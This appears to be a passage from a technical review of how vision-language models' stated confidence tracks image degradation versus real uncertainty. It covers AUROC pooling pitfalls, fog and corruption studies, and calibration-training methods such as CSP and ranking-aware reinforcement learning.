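Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 clean images with 90% accuracy and about 1,000 degraded images with 50% accuracy. A detector states 90% for every clean image and 50% for every degraded one. Its confidence equals its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is 0. There are 1,400 correct answers and 600 wrong ones, which make 840,000 pairs:

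| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Higher confidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Degraded image | 900 × 500 = 450,000 | Correct answer | 450,000 |
| Clean image | Clean image | 900 × 100 = 90,000 | Tie | 45,000 |
| Degraded image | Degraded image | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | Tie | 125,000 |
| Degraded image | Clean image | 500 × 100 = 50,000 | Wrong answer | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 620,000/840,000, or about 0.74, even though the detector performs at chance within each group. The above-chance result comes entirely from comparisons between clean and degraded images.

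Harsher degradation raises the pooled score further. If accuracy on the degraded images were 10% and the detector's confidence on them were also 10%, the pooled AUROC would be 0.90, even though the AUROC within each group would still be 0.5. Pooling can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model's confidence did not depend on image quality but ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, whichever groups the two answers came from. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.70, below the detector's 0.74, although only the second model can detect errors on clean images.

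*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a paper about language models' reasoning, gives the general formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 340,000/840,000, or about 0.40. The within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 0.9.

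In real evaluations, a predictor can achieve a high pooled AUROC from task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a task. A predictor based only on each task's difficulty, with no information about the current attempt, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5, chance level, among attempts at the same task. For language models, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.80 for one certainty score, compared with 0.58 among answers to the same question. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline figure for this reason.

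The between-group part has some value to a user. If an app sent all the degraded images in the example to a person, it would catch 500 of the 600 errors. The other 100 errors, on clean images, would still reach the user with a stated confidence of 90%.

### Four tests

Four kinds of test follow from the two definitions. It helps to include a model that is always confident, because it passes one of them without any ability to assess itself:

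| Test | Real uncertainty | Degradation detector | Always confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar degradation that causes errors | Confidence falls | Falls if the model notices the damage | Stays high |
| Degraded images with a readable answer | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Clean images without the answer | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |

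The most direct test is whether a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones on clean images, but this test needs many errors. With 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, a finely graded confidence that carries no information will have an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 19 of 20 samples. With 90 correct and 10 wrong, the range is about 0.31 to 0.69, so even an AUROC of 0.65 would be weak evidence that the confidence is informative.

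An AUROC above 0.5 on clean images shows that the model's confidence does more than separate bad images from clean ones, but two simpler explanations remain. Clean photographs still differ a little in sharpness and lighting, and a sensitive detector could pick up those differences. The model may also have learned that some kinds of question are hard, and lower its confidence whenever it has to count. Comparing answers to different questions about the same photograph rules out the first explanation, since confidence that depends only on the image would not change, and comparing answers to the same question about different photographs rules out the second. POPE asks six questions per photograph, so it allows the first comparison.

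Testing a model on degradations absent from its training shows how narrow the learned signal is. If a model trained on blur stays confident in fog that ruins its accuracy, it has learned to recognize blur. If its confidence falls, the result is more ambiguous, because a general detector of bad images would do the same. The fairest test holds out a whole family of degradations, since defocus blur is hardly new to a model that has seen motion blur. It should also report AUROC separately for each unfamiliar condition, at a fixed strength.

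Whether a degraded image counts as having a readable answer should depend on the model's measured accuracy. Ferdous's strongest motion blur made images look bad but left the model 93% accurate, so an average confidence near 93% would be right, and 50% would suggest the model was only spotting bad images. If a person can read a label but the model usually can't, low confidence is correct. Passing on readable images means little by itself because a model that is always confident also passes, as the table shows.

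Clean images that lack the answer can help tell the two apart. A model that only detects bad images will stay confident on them because the image quality is good. If a model's confidence drops, it must have used more than image quality, though it may still fail to detect when it has misread an image.

Existing benchmarks supply such images, although not every "unanswerable" question is suitable. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on abstention, describes two of these benchmarks. UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable by, for example, replacing a noun or changing an attribute. MM-UPD has three parts: the correct option is missing, the options do not fit the question, or the question does not fit the image. In the first part, the picture still contains the answer, and in the second, a model can spot the problem from the text alone. The third part is closest to what the test needs.

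Shortcuts can spoil even a suitable test set. He and Chen checked the wording of their questions and also tested a classifier that saw only the image. The second check is especially relevant here because, if images paired with unanswerable questions tend to look different, a detector could pass by spotting that difference. Researchers also cannot identify unanswerable questions by measuring how much the model relies on the image. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) removed the relevant evidence from images and recorded how much this changed the behaviour of InstructBLIP, an older VLM. The size of the change was almost useless for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

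### Mixed results and the untrained baseline

The two hypotheses are extremes, and a real model's confidence may depend on a combination of image quality, the question and the picture's content. For example, its confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well on clean images, which would indicate some real uncertainty, but still fall too far on blurred images that are readable.

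Each test needs the same model before uncertainty training as a baseline. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests, internal signals from models without such training already separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. If training leaves the AUROC on clean images at 0.75 and only lowers confidence on degraded ones, the model has learned to react to degradation but has not become better at separating right from wrong answers on clean images. Without the baseline, a reader might credit the training with the 0.75. The baseline must also use the same signal as the final test, since an AUROC of 0.75 from an internal signal before training doesn't show whether stated confidence has improved.

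Training can also change the answers. A model that stops making obvious mistakes is left with subtler ones, so its AUROC may drop even if its self-assessment is no worse. Having the versions from before and after training rate the same stored answers, as well as their own, would separate changes in the answers from changes in self-assessment.

### GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude 3 on corrupted images

An early study of commercial models shows that the usual measurements do little to distinguish real uncertainty from spotting bad images. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now long superseded. They asked 36 easy questions about ordinary photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 that required counting. They repeated each question with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression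 at five strengths, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell faster than stated confidence, so ECE rose. The rise was clear for all three kinds of damage on the tricky questions, but very small for blur and compression on the easy ones. The models did react somewhat to the damage. For example, as blur increased on a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude's answers got worse and its stated confidence fell to as low as 60%. But confidence mostly stayed between 80% and 100%, so these models look closer to always confident than to what either hypothesis predicts.

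Refusals complicate the comparison because Borszukovszki and colleagues left refused questions out of both accuracy and ECE. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE, but it also refused many more of the tricky questions than the other models. They conclude that refusing can improve calibration. But a degradation detector that refused every badly damaged picture would improve its calibration in the same way, and the study reports no AUROC that could distinguish the two. The models were also more likely to recognise heavy blur and refuse than to recognise noise, which they sometimes mistook for a pointillist painting.

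The counting questions are more informative about clean images. The models had to give a range that would contain the true number 95% of the time, but their ranges contained it less than 25% of the time in most conditions, including on the original photographs. Most of these scenes were almost impossible to count exactly, but the models could have given wider ranges to account for this. With only 13 questions, the percentages are rough, but the shortfall is too large for sample size alone to explain.

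### Confidence in fog

Researchers usually grade image damage on a scale from 1 to 5 that has no physical unit. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used metres instead. They added artificial fog to 1,000 COCO photographs according to a standard model of how light travels through it:

$$I = J e^{-\beta z} + B(1 - e^{-\beta z}), \qquad V = \frac{3.912}{\beta}.$$

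$J$ is the original colour of a point, $z$ is its distance from the camera, $B$ is the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ is the fog's density and $I$ is the resulting colour. The visibility $V$ is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, an object 14 metres away keeps about 42% of its contrast. Another program estimated the distances from the clean photographs, so the values in metres depend on its accuracy.

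A red box marked one object in each picture, and five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters chose its name from four options. In a separate run they could also abstain, with one of two wordings. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, in per cent:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Abstains: "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Abstains: "I don't know" |
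|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 62.5 m | 97 | 99 | 95 | 8 | 1 |
| 31.3 m | 92 | 97 | 94 | 18 | 3 |
| 15.6 m | 74 | 91 | 93 | 44 | 19 |
| 7.8 m | 38 | 82 | 90 | 85 | 53 |
| 1.95 m | 25 | 81 | 90 | 93 | 64 |

At 1.95 metres the model was guessing, but its average confidence was still 81% by token probability and 90% by its own statement. Fauzan and Surya summarise the lag with a "blind-spot width":

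$$W = \log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}.$$

$V_{\text{acc}}$ is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to chance, and $V_{\text{aware}}$ is the visibility at which confidence has done so. For abstention, halfway means halfway from the clean rate to 100%. If accuracy and confidence fall together, $W$ is 0. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy reached its halfway point at 12.4 metres and confidence never did, so $W$ is at least $\log_{10}(12.4/1.95) = 0.80$, meaning that visibility would have to fall by at least another factor of six for confidence to reach its halfway point. Four of the five models had a lag of this size in their token probabilities. The fifth, SmolVLM2, was underconfident throughout, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

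$W$ shows whether average confidence follows the loss of visibility, but it can't separate the two hypotheses, because a detector that converted fog density into the right accuracy would also have a $W$ of 0. The AUROC at a fixed visibility is more useful, and for Qwen3-VL-2B's token probability it was 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres. As with Ferdous's filters, damage of equal strength can't produce such values by itself. But fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a detector that judged the clarity of the boxed area could also score above 0.5.

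At 1.95 metres the AUROC was 0.53. Fauzan and Surya describe this as a loss of discrimination, but when all the answers are guesses, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.5, because it would state 25% confidence for every picture. The model's failure at that level was that its confidence stayed so high. The same reasoning applies to the small models that Ferdous tested in severe darkness.

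Abstention followed accuracy much more closely, as long as the option to abstain described the image as unclear. At 7.8 metres, the four models other than SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of the pictures. Replacing that option with "I don't know" cut Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 85% to 53%, and in simulated murky water its rate never exceeded 30%. InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B changed less, and Gemma-4-E2B hardly changed at all. For Qwen3-VL-2B, at least, part of the apparent awareness of uncertainty seems to be an ability to identify a picture as unclear when that option is offered.

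SmolVLM2 shows why abstention rates need a clean baseline. It chose "too unclear" for every picture in thick fog, but also for 96% of the clean photographs, although it named the object correctly in 85% of them when it had to answer. When the option was "I don't know" instead, it still abstained on 48% of the clean photographs.

The models do not behave like strict detectors either. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions about the same boxes, such as "Is the object inside the red box a car?" At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on 1% of these questions, compared with 85% when it had to name the object. InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence in its yes-or-no answers fell from 94% on clean photographs to 40% in the thickest fog, while its confidence in naming the object rose slightly, from 90% to 93%. The pictures were the same in each comparison, so image quality alone cannot explain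 these differences. Part of the explanation may be that the models took the yes-or-no question to be about whether the object was visible, since they answered "no" to almost everything in thick fog.

This preprint covers only small models and synthetic fog, with no human comparison. It also provides little evidence about errors on clean photographs, because Qwen3-VL-2B misnamed only about ten of the 1,000 objects. The widely used ImageNet-C fog, at severities 1 to 5, corresponded to a visibility of roughly 110 down to 55 metres and left every model within five points of its clean accuracy. A model that lost much of its confidence at severity 5 would therefore be reacting to the look of the fog. These pictures are useful for testing whether confidence stays high on readable images, but poorly suited to testing whether a model notices its failures.

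### When worse pictures give better answers

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports exceptions to the assumption behind degradation detectors, that worse pictures mean less reliable answers. The researchers added noise, blur, snow or fog to the images of several benchmarks. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly better with every kind of damage, by 1.1 points on average. Fog raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 26.5% to 30.7%. They suggest that degradation can focus the model's attention on the relevant parts of the picture.

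The gains are modest, and the table has many more losses. Both LLaVA models were already weak at this task, so lucky changes of answer could account for some of the improvement. The stronger Qwen2.5-VL-3B did not improve on MathVista under any of the five kinds of damage, and its score fell by up to nine points.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called BENCH-C to examine what lies behind such changes. Sui and colleagues chose its 849 multiple-choice questions from 4,000 because damage to the picture changed the answers of three small models. They tested 13 VLMs on these questions with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. They too report that mild corruption can raise accuracy, although every model lost between 4 and 12 points on average over all conditions.

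Across all pairs of original and corrupted pictures, corruption turned a right answer wrong in 12.0% of cases and a wrong answer right in 4.8%. Sui and colleagues interpret the corrections mostly as instability, because the corrections accompany larger losses elsewhere. The selection of questions favours unstable ones, so these percentages would be smaller on an ordinary test.

In these models, which had no uncertainty training, confidence also changed little when images were corrupted, so it was a poor indicator of degradation. The probability of the chosen option fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points when the answer stayed right and 0.6 points when it stayed wrong. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the reported change implies that average confidence in the wrong answer was at least 68%.

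Accuracy and the quality of the confidence signal can also move in opposite directions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which corrupting the images of a driving benchmark slightly raised accuracy and lowered ECE, but reduced AUROC under every corruption. The system would seem more reliable on the corrupted images if judged only by accuracy and ECE.

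The larger problem with using image quality as a stand-in for reliability is that its effect depends heavily on the task. In Xing and colleagues' results, the same defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 24 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, but by only 4 points on ScienceQA's picture questions. It lowered LLaVA-1.6's score by 12 points on TextVQA and raised it by about 1 on ScienceQA. A detector that assigns a single confidence to that level of blur will therefore be wrong for at least one of the two tasks.

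## What does training on degraded images teach?

Training on degraded images can teach a model to lower its confidence when an image, or the relevant part of it, looks damaged. Some of the benefit seems to carry over to clean images, but the measured gains there are mostly small or hard to interpret. No results from the four training methods examined here show that a model reliably detects its own misreadings of a clean image.

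Training on degraded images is attractive because the labels are easy to produce. Software can add a known amount of noise to any picture, and nobody has to check whether the model's answer is right. But the label records only the amount of noise in the picture, so a hallucination about a clean photograph gets the same label as a correct answer.

### Labels set by the amount of noise

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, add noise only to the object that a question is about. Their method, Calibration through Semantic Perturbation (CSP), takes pictures with questions and answers from an existing training set and prepares each one in four steps:

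1. A small language model picks the most important noun from the question and answer, such as "steak".
2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, finds the steak in the picture, and a second program, Segment Anything, traces its outline.
3. The software draws a target confidence $c$ between 0% and 100% and adds noise inside the outline in proportion to $100\% - c$. The plate and the background stay sharp.
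4. The VLM receives the altered picture with the question and answer, and learns to reply with $c$ when the prompt asks how certain it is about the answer.

The number of noise steps, rounded to a whole number, is

$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right),$$

so a target of 70% gives the steak 30% of the maximum. Each step shrinks the original pixel values by a constant factor and adds a little random noise. The original signal therefore fades exponentially, while the target falls in a straight line. If the maximum leaves 1% of the signal, for example, a target of 90% leaves 63% of it and a target of 50% leaves 10%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a model can still answer correctly at each level, so "50%" on this scale is a convention and not a measured chance of being right.

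Training first uses ordinary fine-tuning to make the target number, $c$, more probable. It then uses SimPO, a preference optimisation algorithm, to train the model to prefer $c$ to its opposite, $100\% - c$. If the target is 90%, the model learns to favour "90%" over "10%".

Neither stage accounts for whether the answer is correct. An untouched picture always has a target of 100%, so if the training set contains a wrong answer about it, the model learns to be certain of the mistake. Conversely, the target is 0% when noise hides a steak completely, even though the model may well guess "steak" correctly from the plate and cutlery. The procedure also has no natural way to include invented objects, because an object that isn't in the picture, such as a potted plant, has no pixels to cover with noise.

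CSP adds noise to only one object, however, so it trains more than a detector of bad pictures. The right confidence depends on the question. A question about the steak can have a target of 20%, while one about the plate would have a target of 100%. A model could learn from this to be confident only when the object an answer mentions is clearly visible. An absent plant isn't clearly visible either, so the training could also lower the model's confidence in hallucinations.

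### Does the lesson carry over to undamaged pictures?

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on POPE and AMBER without adding noise to the pictures. Their main score is the share of questions for which the model gives the right answer a higher stated confidence than the wrong one. The table shows it before and after training:

| Model | Score, POPE adversarial | ECE, POPE adversarial | Score, AMBER attributes | ECE, AMBER attributes |
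|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.548 → 0.441 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 0.473 → 0.416 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.04 → 0.72 | 0.477 → 0.395 | 0.13 → 0.78 | 0.469 → 0.395 |
| InternVL2 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.185 → 0.129 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 0.250 → 0.225 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.28 → 0.64 | 0.379 → 0.240 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.395 → 0.288 |

Every score and every ECE improved, which is evidence that training on noisy objects affects confidence about clean ones. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Qwen2-VL started between 0.04 and 0.11 on the three versions of POPE, well below the 0.5 that random "yes" or "no" answers would give. It got 86% of the questions right on MME, a general test of visual skills, so its low POPE scores didn't come from not knowing the answers.

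The most likely explanation is that the untrained model often failed to give usable numbers, though this is an inference. It may have left the number out, or given "yes" and "no" the same one. The ECE supports the second possibility. A model that states 98% for both answers is right half the time, so its ECE over all the answers is 0.48, almost exactly Qwen2-VL's starting value. If ties count as errors, such a model would score close to 0, and much of the jump from 0.04 to 0.72 would come from learning to give the two answers different numbers.

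Stated confidence remained far from actual accuracy, with Qwen2-VL's ECE close to 0.4 on every test. On the same reading, the trained model might state 92% for the right answer and 88% for the wrong one. It would usually give the right answer the higher confidence, but a user who saw only the wrong answer would still see 88%.

The InternVL2 result is cleaner evidence because the model started above chance, scoring 0.66 on adversarial POPE. Training raised that score to 0.78 and lowered the ECE by about a third. On the random version, where the absent objects are easier to reject, the score rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

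Practice with percentages cannot be the whole explanation either. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the entire picture and otherwise kept the method the same. Qwen2-VL practised the same kind of reply with the same range of numbers, but its calibration on adversarial POPE did not improve. One would expect this of a degradation detector, because judging the noise in the whole picture gives no basis for assigning "yes" and "no" different numbers when the picture is clean. The comparison covers only one model and one version of POPE, but it is the most direct evidence that the location of the noise matters. Training on the original data without noise didn't help, and neither did preference optimisation without the fine-tuning stage.

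CSP may work partly by bringing a model's stated confidence closer to its existing internal uncertainty. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that internal signals in models without CSP training contain information about the models' errors. After CSP training, stated confidence followed the model's internal probability more closely. On AMBER's attribute questions, the rank correlation between the two rose from −0.10 to 0.53 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.49 to 0.76 for InternVL2. This closer match would be useful on clean images even if the model's internal signals had become no better at detecting errors.

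Zhao and colleagues also report that AUROC rose for every model on AMBER's attribute questions, but they show the values only in graphs. For Qwen-VL on the same questions, the Brier score fell from 0.47 to 0.28, which is still slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering "50%" every time.

### Penalising equal confidence in clean and damaged pictures

Other methods compare the model's confidence on a clean picture with its confidence on a damaged copy, instead of prescribing a confidence value. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) adds two comparisons to reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers to each question and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward ordinarily depends on whether the answer is right, so a confident mistake is penalized no more than a hesitant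 one.

The first comparison, the clean–corrupted loss, uses the confidence $c_0$ that the model states for the clean picture and $c_s$ for a copy with corruption of severity $s$:

$$\ell_{\text{corr}} = \max(0,\; c_s - c_0 + m + \alpha s).$$

The loss is zero only if the model's confidence is at least $m + \alpha s$ lower on the corrupted copy than on the clean image, a gap that grows with severity. The loss does not depend on whether either answer is correct. Suppose the required gap is 0.1 and the model answers correctly on both images with a confidence of 0.8. It receives a penalty of 0.1, although both answers warrant the same confidence. The model can also avoid the penalty by raising its confidence on the clean image instead of lowering it on the corrupted copy, which makes it more overconfident if the clean-image answer is a hallucination.

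The second comparison, the ranking loss, uses two answers to the same question about the same picture. If answer $i$ is right and answer $j$ is wrong, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; 0.05 - (c_i - c_j)),$$

which is zero if the right answer's confidence is at least five points higher. A degradation detector can't satisfy this, because both answers come from the same picture. The ranking loss is therefore the part of the method that directly addresses errors on clean images.

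Cui and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and geometry. They damaged the pictures with eight filters (three kinds of noise, fog, brightness, contrast, warping and JPEG compression) and tested on six benchmarks with the same eight filters. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where "severe" is the average of the three highest of five severities. The last two columns add accuracy and ECE, which gives the highest average confidence the model can have stated:

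| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe | ECE, clean | ECE, severe | Highest average confidence, clean | Highest average confidence, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.323 | 0.340 | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| With clean–corrupted loss | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.299 | 0.314 | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| With ranking loss | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
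| With both | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 91.3% | 91.8% |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the ECE was 0.323 on clean pictures and only 0.017 higher on severely corrupted ones, so about 95% of the miscalibration under severe corruption was present without any damage. Accuracy hardly changed either. At the two mildest severities, which made up 90% of the damaged training pictures, accuracy was 0.631, slightly higher than on clean pictures. The clean–corrupted loss therefore penalised the model for not being more confident on clean pictures than on damaged ones, even though it was about equally reliable on both.

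The loss lowered ECE by 0.024 on clean pictures and by 0.026 on severely corrupted ones. A general fall in confidence would have the same effect, and the last two columns suggest that this happened. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by about three points on both kinds of picture and remained equal between them. The loss would then have failed to teach the model to react to damage, which was its purpose. The same calculation gives nearly equal average confidence on clean and damaged pictures for the other two models. Cui and colleagues don't report average confidence, so a real gap could exist if the models were underconfident on some answers.

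Results for the other models were less consistent. The clean–corrupted loss lowered ECE for Qwen2.5-VL-3B by about as much as for the 7B model. For InternVL-3.5-8B, it left ECE almost unchanged on clean images (0.354 to 0.350) and raised it slightly on severely corrupted ones (0.364 to 0.369), while its accuracy rose by seven to nine points.

The ranking loss raised accuracy and made ECE slightly worse for both Qwen models. It is meant to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which AUROC would measure directly, but neither the main results nor the appendices include AUROC. The table gives some reason to doubt that the loss achieved this. If the 7B model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on severely corrupted images was 99.8%, too high to allow a five-point difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

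The ranking results differ from those of ordinary reinforcement learning by the same amounts in every severity band and for both Qwen models. Accuracy is exactly 0.030 higher, and ECE and the Brier score are each exactly 0.010 higher. Separate training runs rarely differ by such constant amounts, so these rows need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

The 7B model was best calibrated when trained with both losses, with an ECE of 0.270 and a Brier score of 0.285 on clean images. That is still poor, because giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that benchmark, would produce a Brier score of 0.23 or less.

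### Does the strength of the damage matter?

Cui and colleagues also trained five versions of the 7B model, each on a single severity of corruption, and tested each version on clean images and on all five severities. The two versions trained on mild corruption had lower ECE and Brier scores than the other three at every test severity, including the strongest. They conclude that heavy corruption destabilises training and that a mild level transfers best.

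The effect of training on mild damage carried over to stronger damage, but only of types seen in training. Each version of the model was better or worse across the whole range of damage, which also fits a general shift in confidence. If the models had mainly learned to respond to visible damage, training on heavy damage should have helped most on heavily damaged images.

In the version with both losses, raising the weight of the clean–corrupted loss from 0 to 0.3 lowered the average ECE from 0.340 to 0.284. At 0.4, ECE rose again and accuracy fell to 0.589, so developers can't keep improving calibration by increasing the weight.

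### Adding correctness to the comparison

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, reward a gap between original and noised pictures too, but they also use correctness on the original. They measure confidence inside the model. At each position in the response, they take the $k$ most probable tokens, with probabilities $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$, and average over all $T$ positions:

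$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}\right).$$

The paper describes low values of $C$ as certainty, but for two or more tokens the formula works the other way. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 98% and 1% give 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69. The reward treats high values as confidence, in agreement with the formula:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta\,(C - C')\big) + (2a - 1)\,C_{\text{norm}}.$$

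$C'$ is the confidence for the noised copy, $C_{\text{norm}}$ is a rescaled version of $C$, and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term grows with the gap in confidence, whether or not the noise has made the answer less reliable. The second term adds the confidence on the original picture if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong, so it penalises confident hallucinations on clean pictures.

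But the second term does not reward accurate percentages. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $(2p - 1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$. The model does best by expressing maximum confidence when $p$ is above one half and minimum confidence when it is below, so it never gains by expressing 70% confidence.

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, adding noise to regions that CLIP's attention marked as important. They then tested it on Math-Vision's mathematical problems, with the original images and four kinds of alteration. The middle columns show how much $C$ changed when the picture did:

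| Picture | Change in confidence, before training | Change in confidence, after training | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.548 | 0.594 |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 0.552 | 0.573 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 0.600 | 0.617 |

After training, the model's confidence fell under all four alterations, although it had been trained only on noise. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to recognise insufficient visual evidence. The AUROC results offer less support for that conclusion. On noised images, confidence fell more than four times as much as before, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed the same.

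AUROC rose most on the original pictures, which would not happen if the model had only learned to detect degradation. The correctness term is a plausible cause, because it works on the original pictures directly. No version of the model was trained without the noise term, so the results can't show whether noise contributed.

An AUROC of 0.594 is also weak, not far above guessing. If the test used all 3,040 Math-Vision problems, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But parts of the paper report the same accuracy figures for a much smaller subset, where chance could plausibly explain the rise.

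During training, ECE on the original images fell from 0.646 to 0.622, while accuracy on Math-Vision rose by more, from 23.0% to 26.4%. The drop in ECE may therefore come entirely from more correct answers, not from lower confidence in wrong ones.

The paper's much larger headline gains come from sampling eight answers and consulting Gemini 2.5 Pro as an expert. The full system, which does both, reached 38.0% on Math-Vision without the confidence training and 42.4% with it.

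### Labels based on legibility

In documents, each letter can be labelled as still readable or not, which is more precise than labelling the amount of noise. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built the KIE-HVQA benchmark from receipts, identity cards and other documents with damaged text. On this benchmark, the model should copy clear letters, copy partly hidden letters that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for unreadable ones.

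The middle case is valuable because it separates letters that are damaged from letters that can't be read, so a model that leaves out every blurred letter fails on it. The labels aren't entirely human judgements, since He and colleagues used GPT models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B to check which damaged letters were visible.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on artificial examples with written reasoning about the damage, then used reinforcement learning. The reward combines scores for the clear letters, the unclear letters and the final text, each computed from the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's text into the reference:

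$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

In He and colleagues' example, the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful" are completely hidden, and the reference has spaces in their place. A model that writes "Beautiful" makes two errors in nine characters and scores 0.78, although it has guessed the word correctly. This scoring makes sense for an identity number, where a plausible guess can do harm, but it again rewards matching what is visible rather than being correct.

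The trained model averaged 58% on KIE-HVQA, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning alone reached 52%. The improvement over the original Qwen model is uncertain, because the table gives the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models identical results in every column. Part of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from learning the answer format, because GPT-4o scored only 23% on perfectly clear letters but matched the trained model on a standard test of text in photographs.

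The study used that standard test, OCRBench, to check performance on ordinary text. The trained model scored 180 on text in scenes, 179 on documents and 183 on extracting key information, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original, so it can't have left out readable text often. OCRBench doesn't measure confidence or refusals, so the scores don't show whether the model became less confident in its remaining mistakes or more likely to decline to answer instead of making them.

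### How the methods do on the four tests

The published experiments cover only parts of the four tests described earlier:

| Method | Clean images only | Unfamiliar degradation | Degraded but readable | Clean, without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | AUROC rose on AMBER attributes, values only in graphs | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Ranking-Aware Calibration | ECE and Brier improved, no AUROC | New severities only, same eight filters | Confidence apparently stayed high | Not run |
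| Du and colleagues' training | AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594 | Confidence fell for three new alterations | Not run separately | Not run |
| KIE-HVQA training | Accuracy kept, no confidence measure | Not reported separately | Part of the training and of a mixed score | Not run |

Ranking-Aware Calibration nearly passes the third test, because accuracy and, apparently, confidence hardly fall on its corrupted images. But a model that is always confident would produce the same result, and the high ECE suggests that this one is still overconfident nearly everywhere.

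Du and colleagues' three new alterations are the best test of unfamiliar degradation in these studies, but a model that only detected whether a picture had been altered would also lower its confidence on them. Confidence fell almost as much for a changed viewpoint as for noise. That drop was a mistake if the problem was still readable from the new viewpoint, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for each alteration.

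The last column would be the easiest to fill, because He and Chen's unedited photographs with unanswerable questions already exist.

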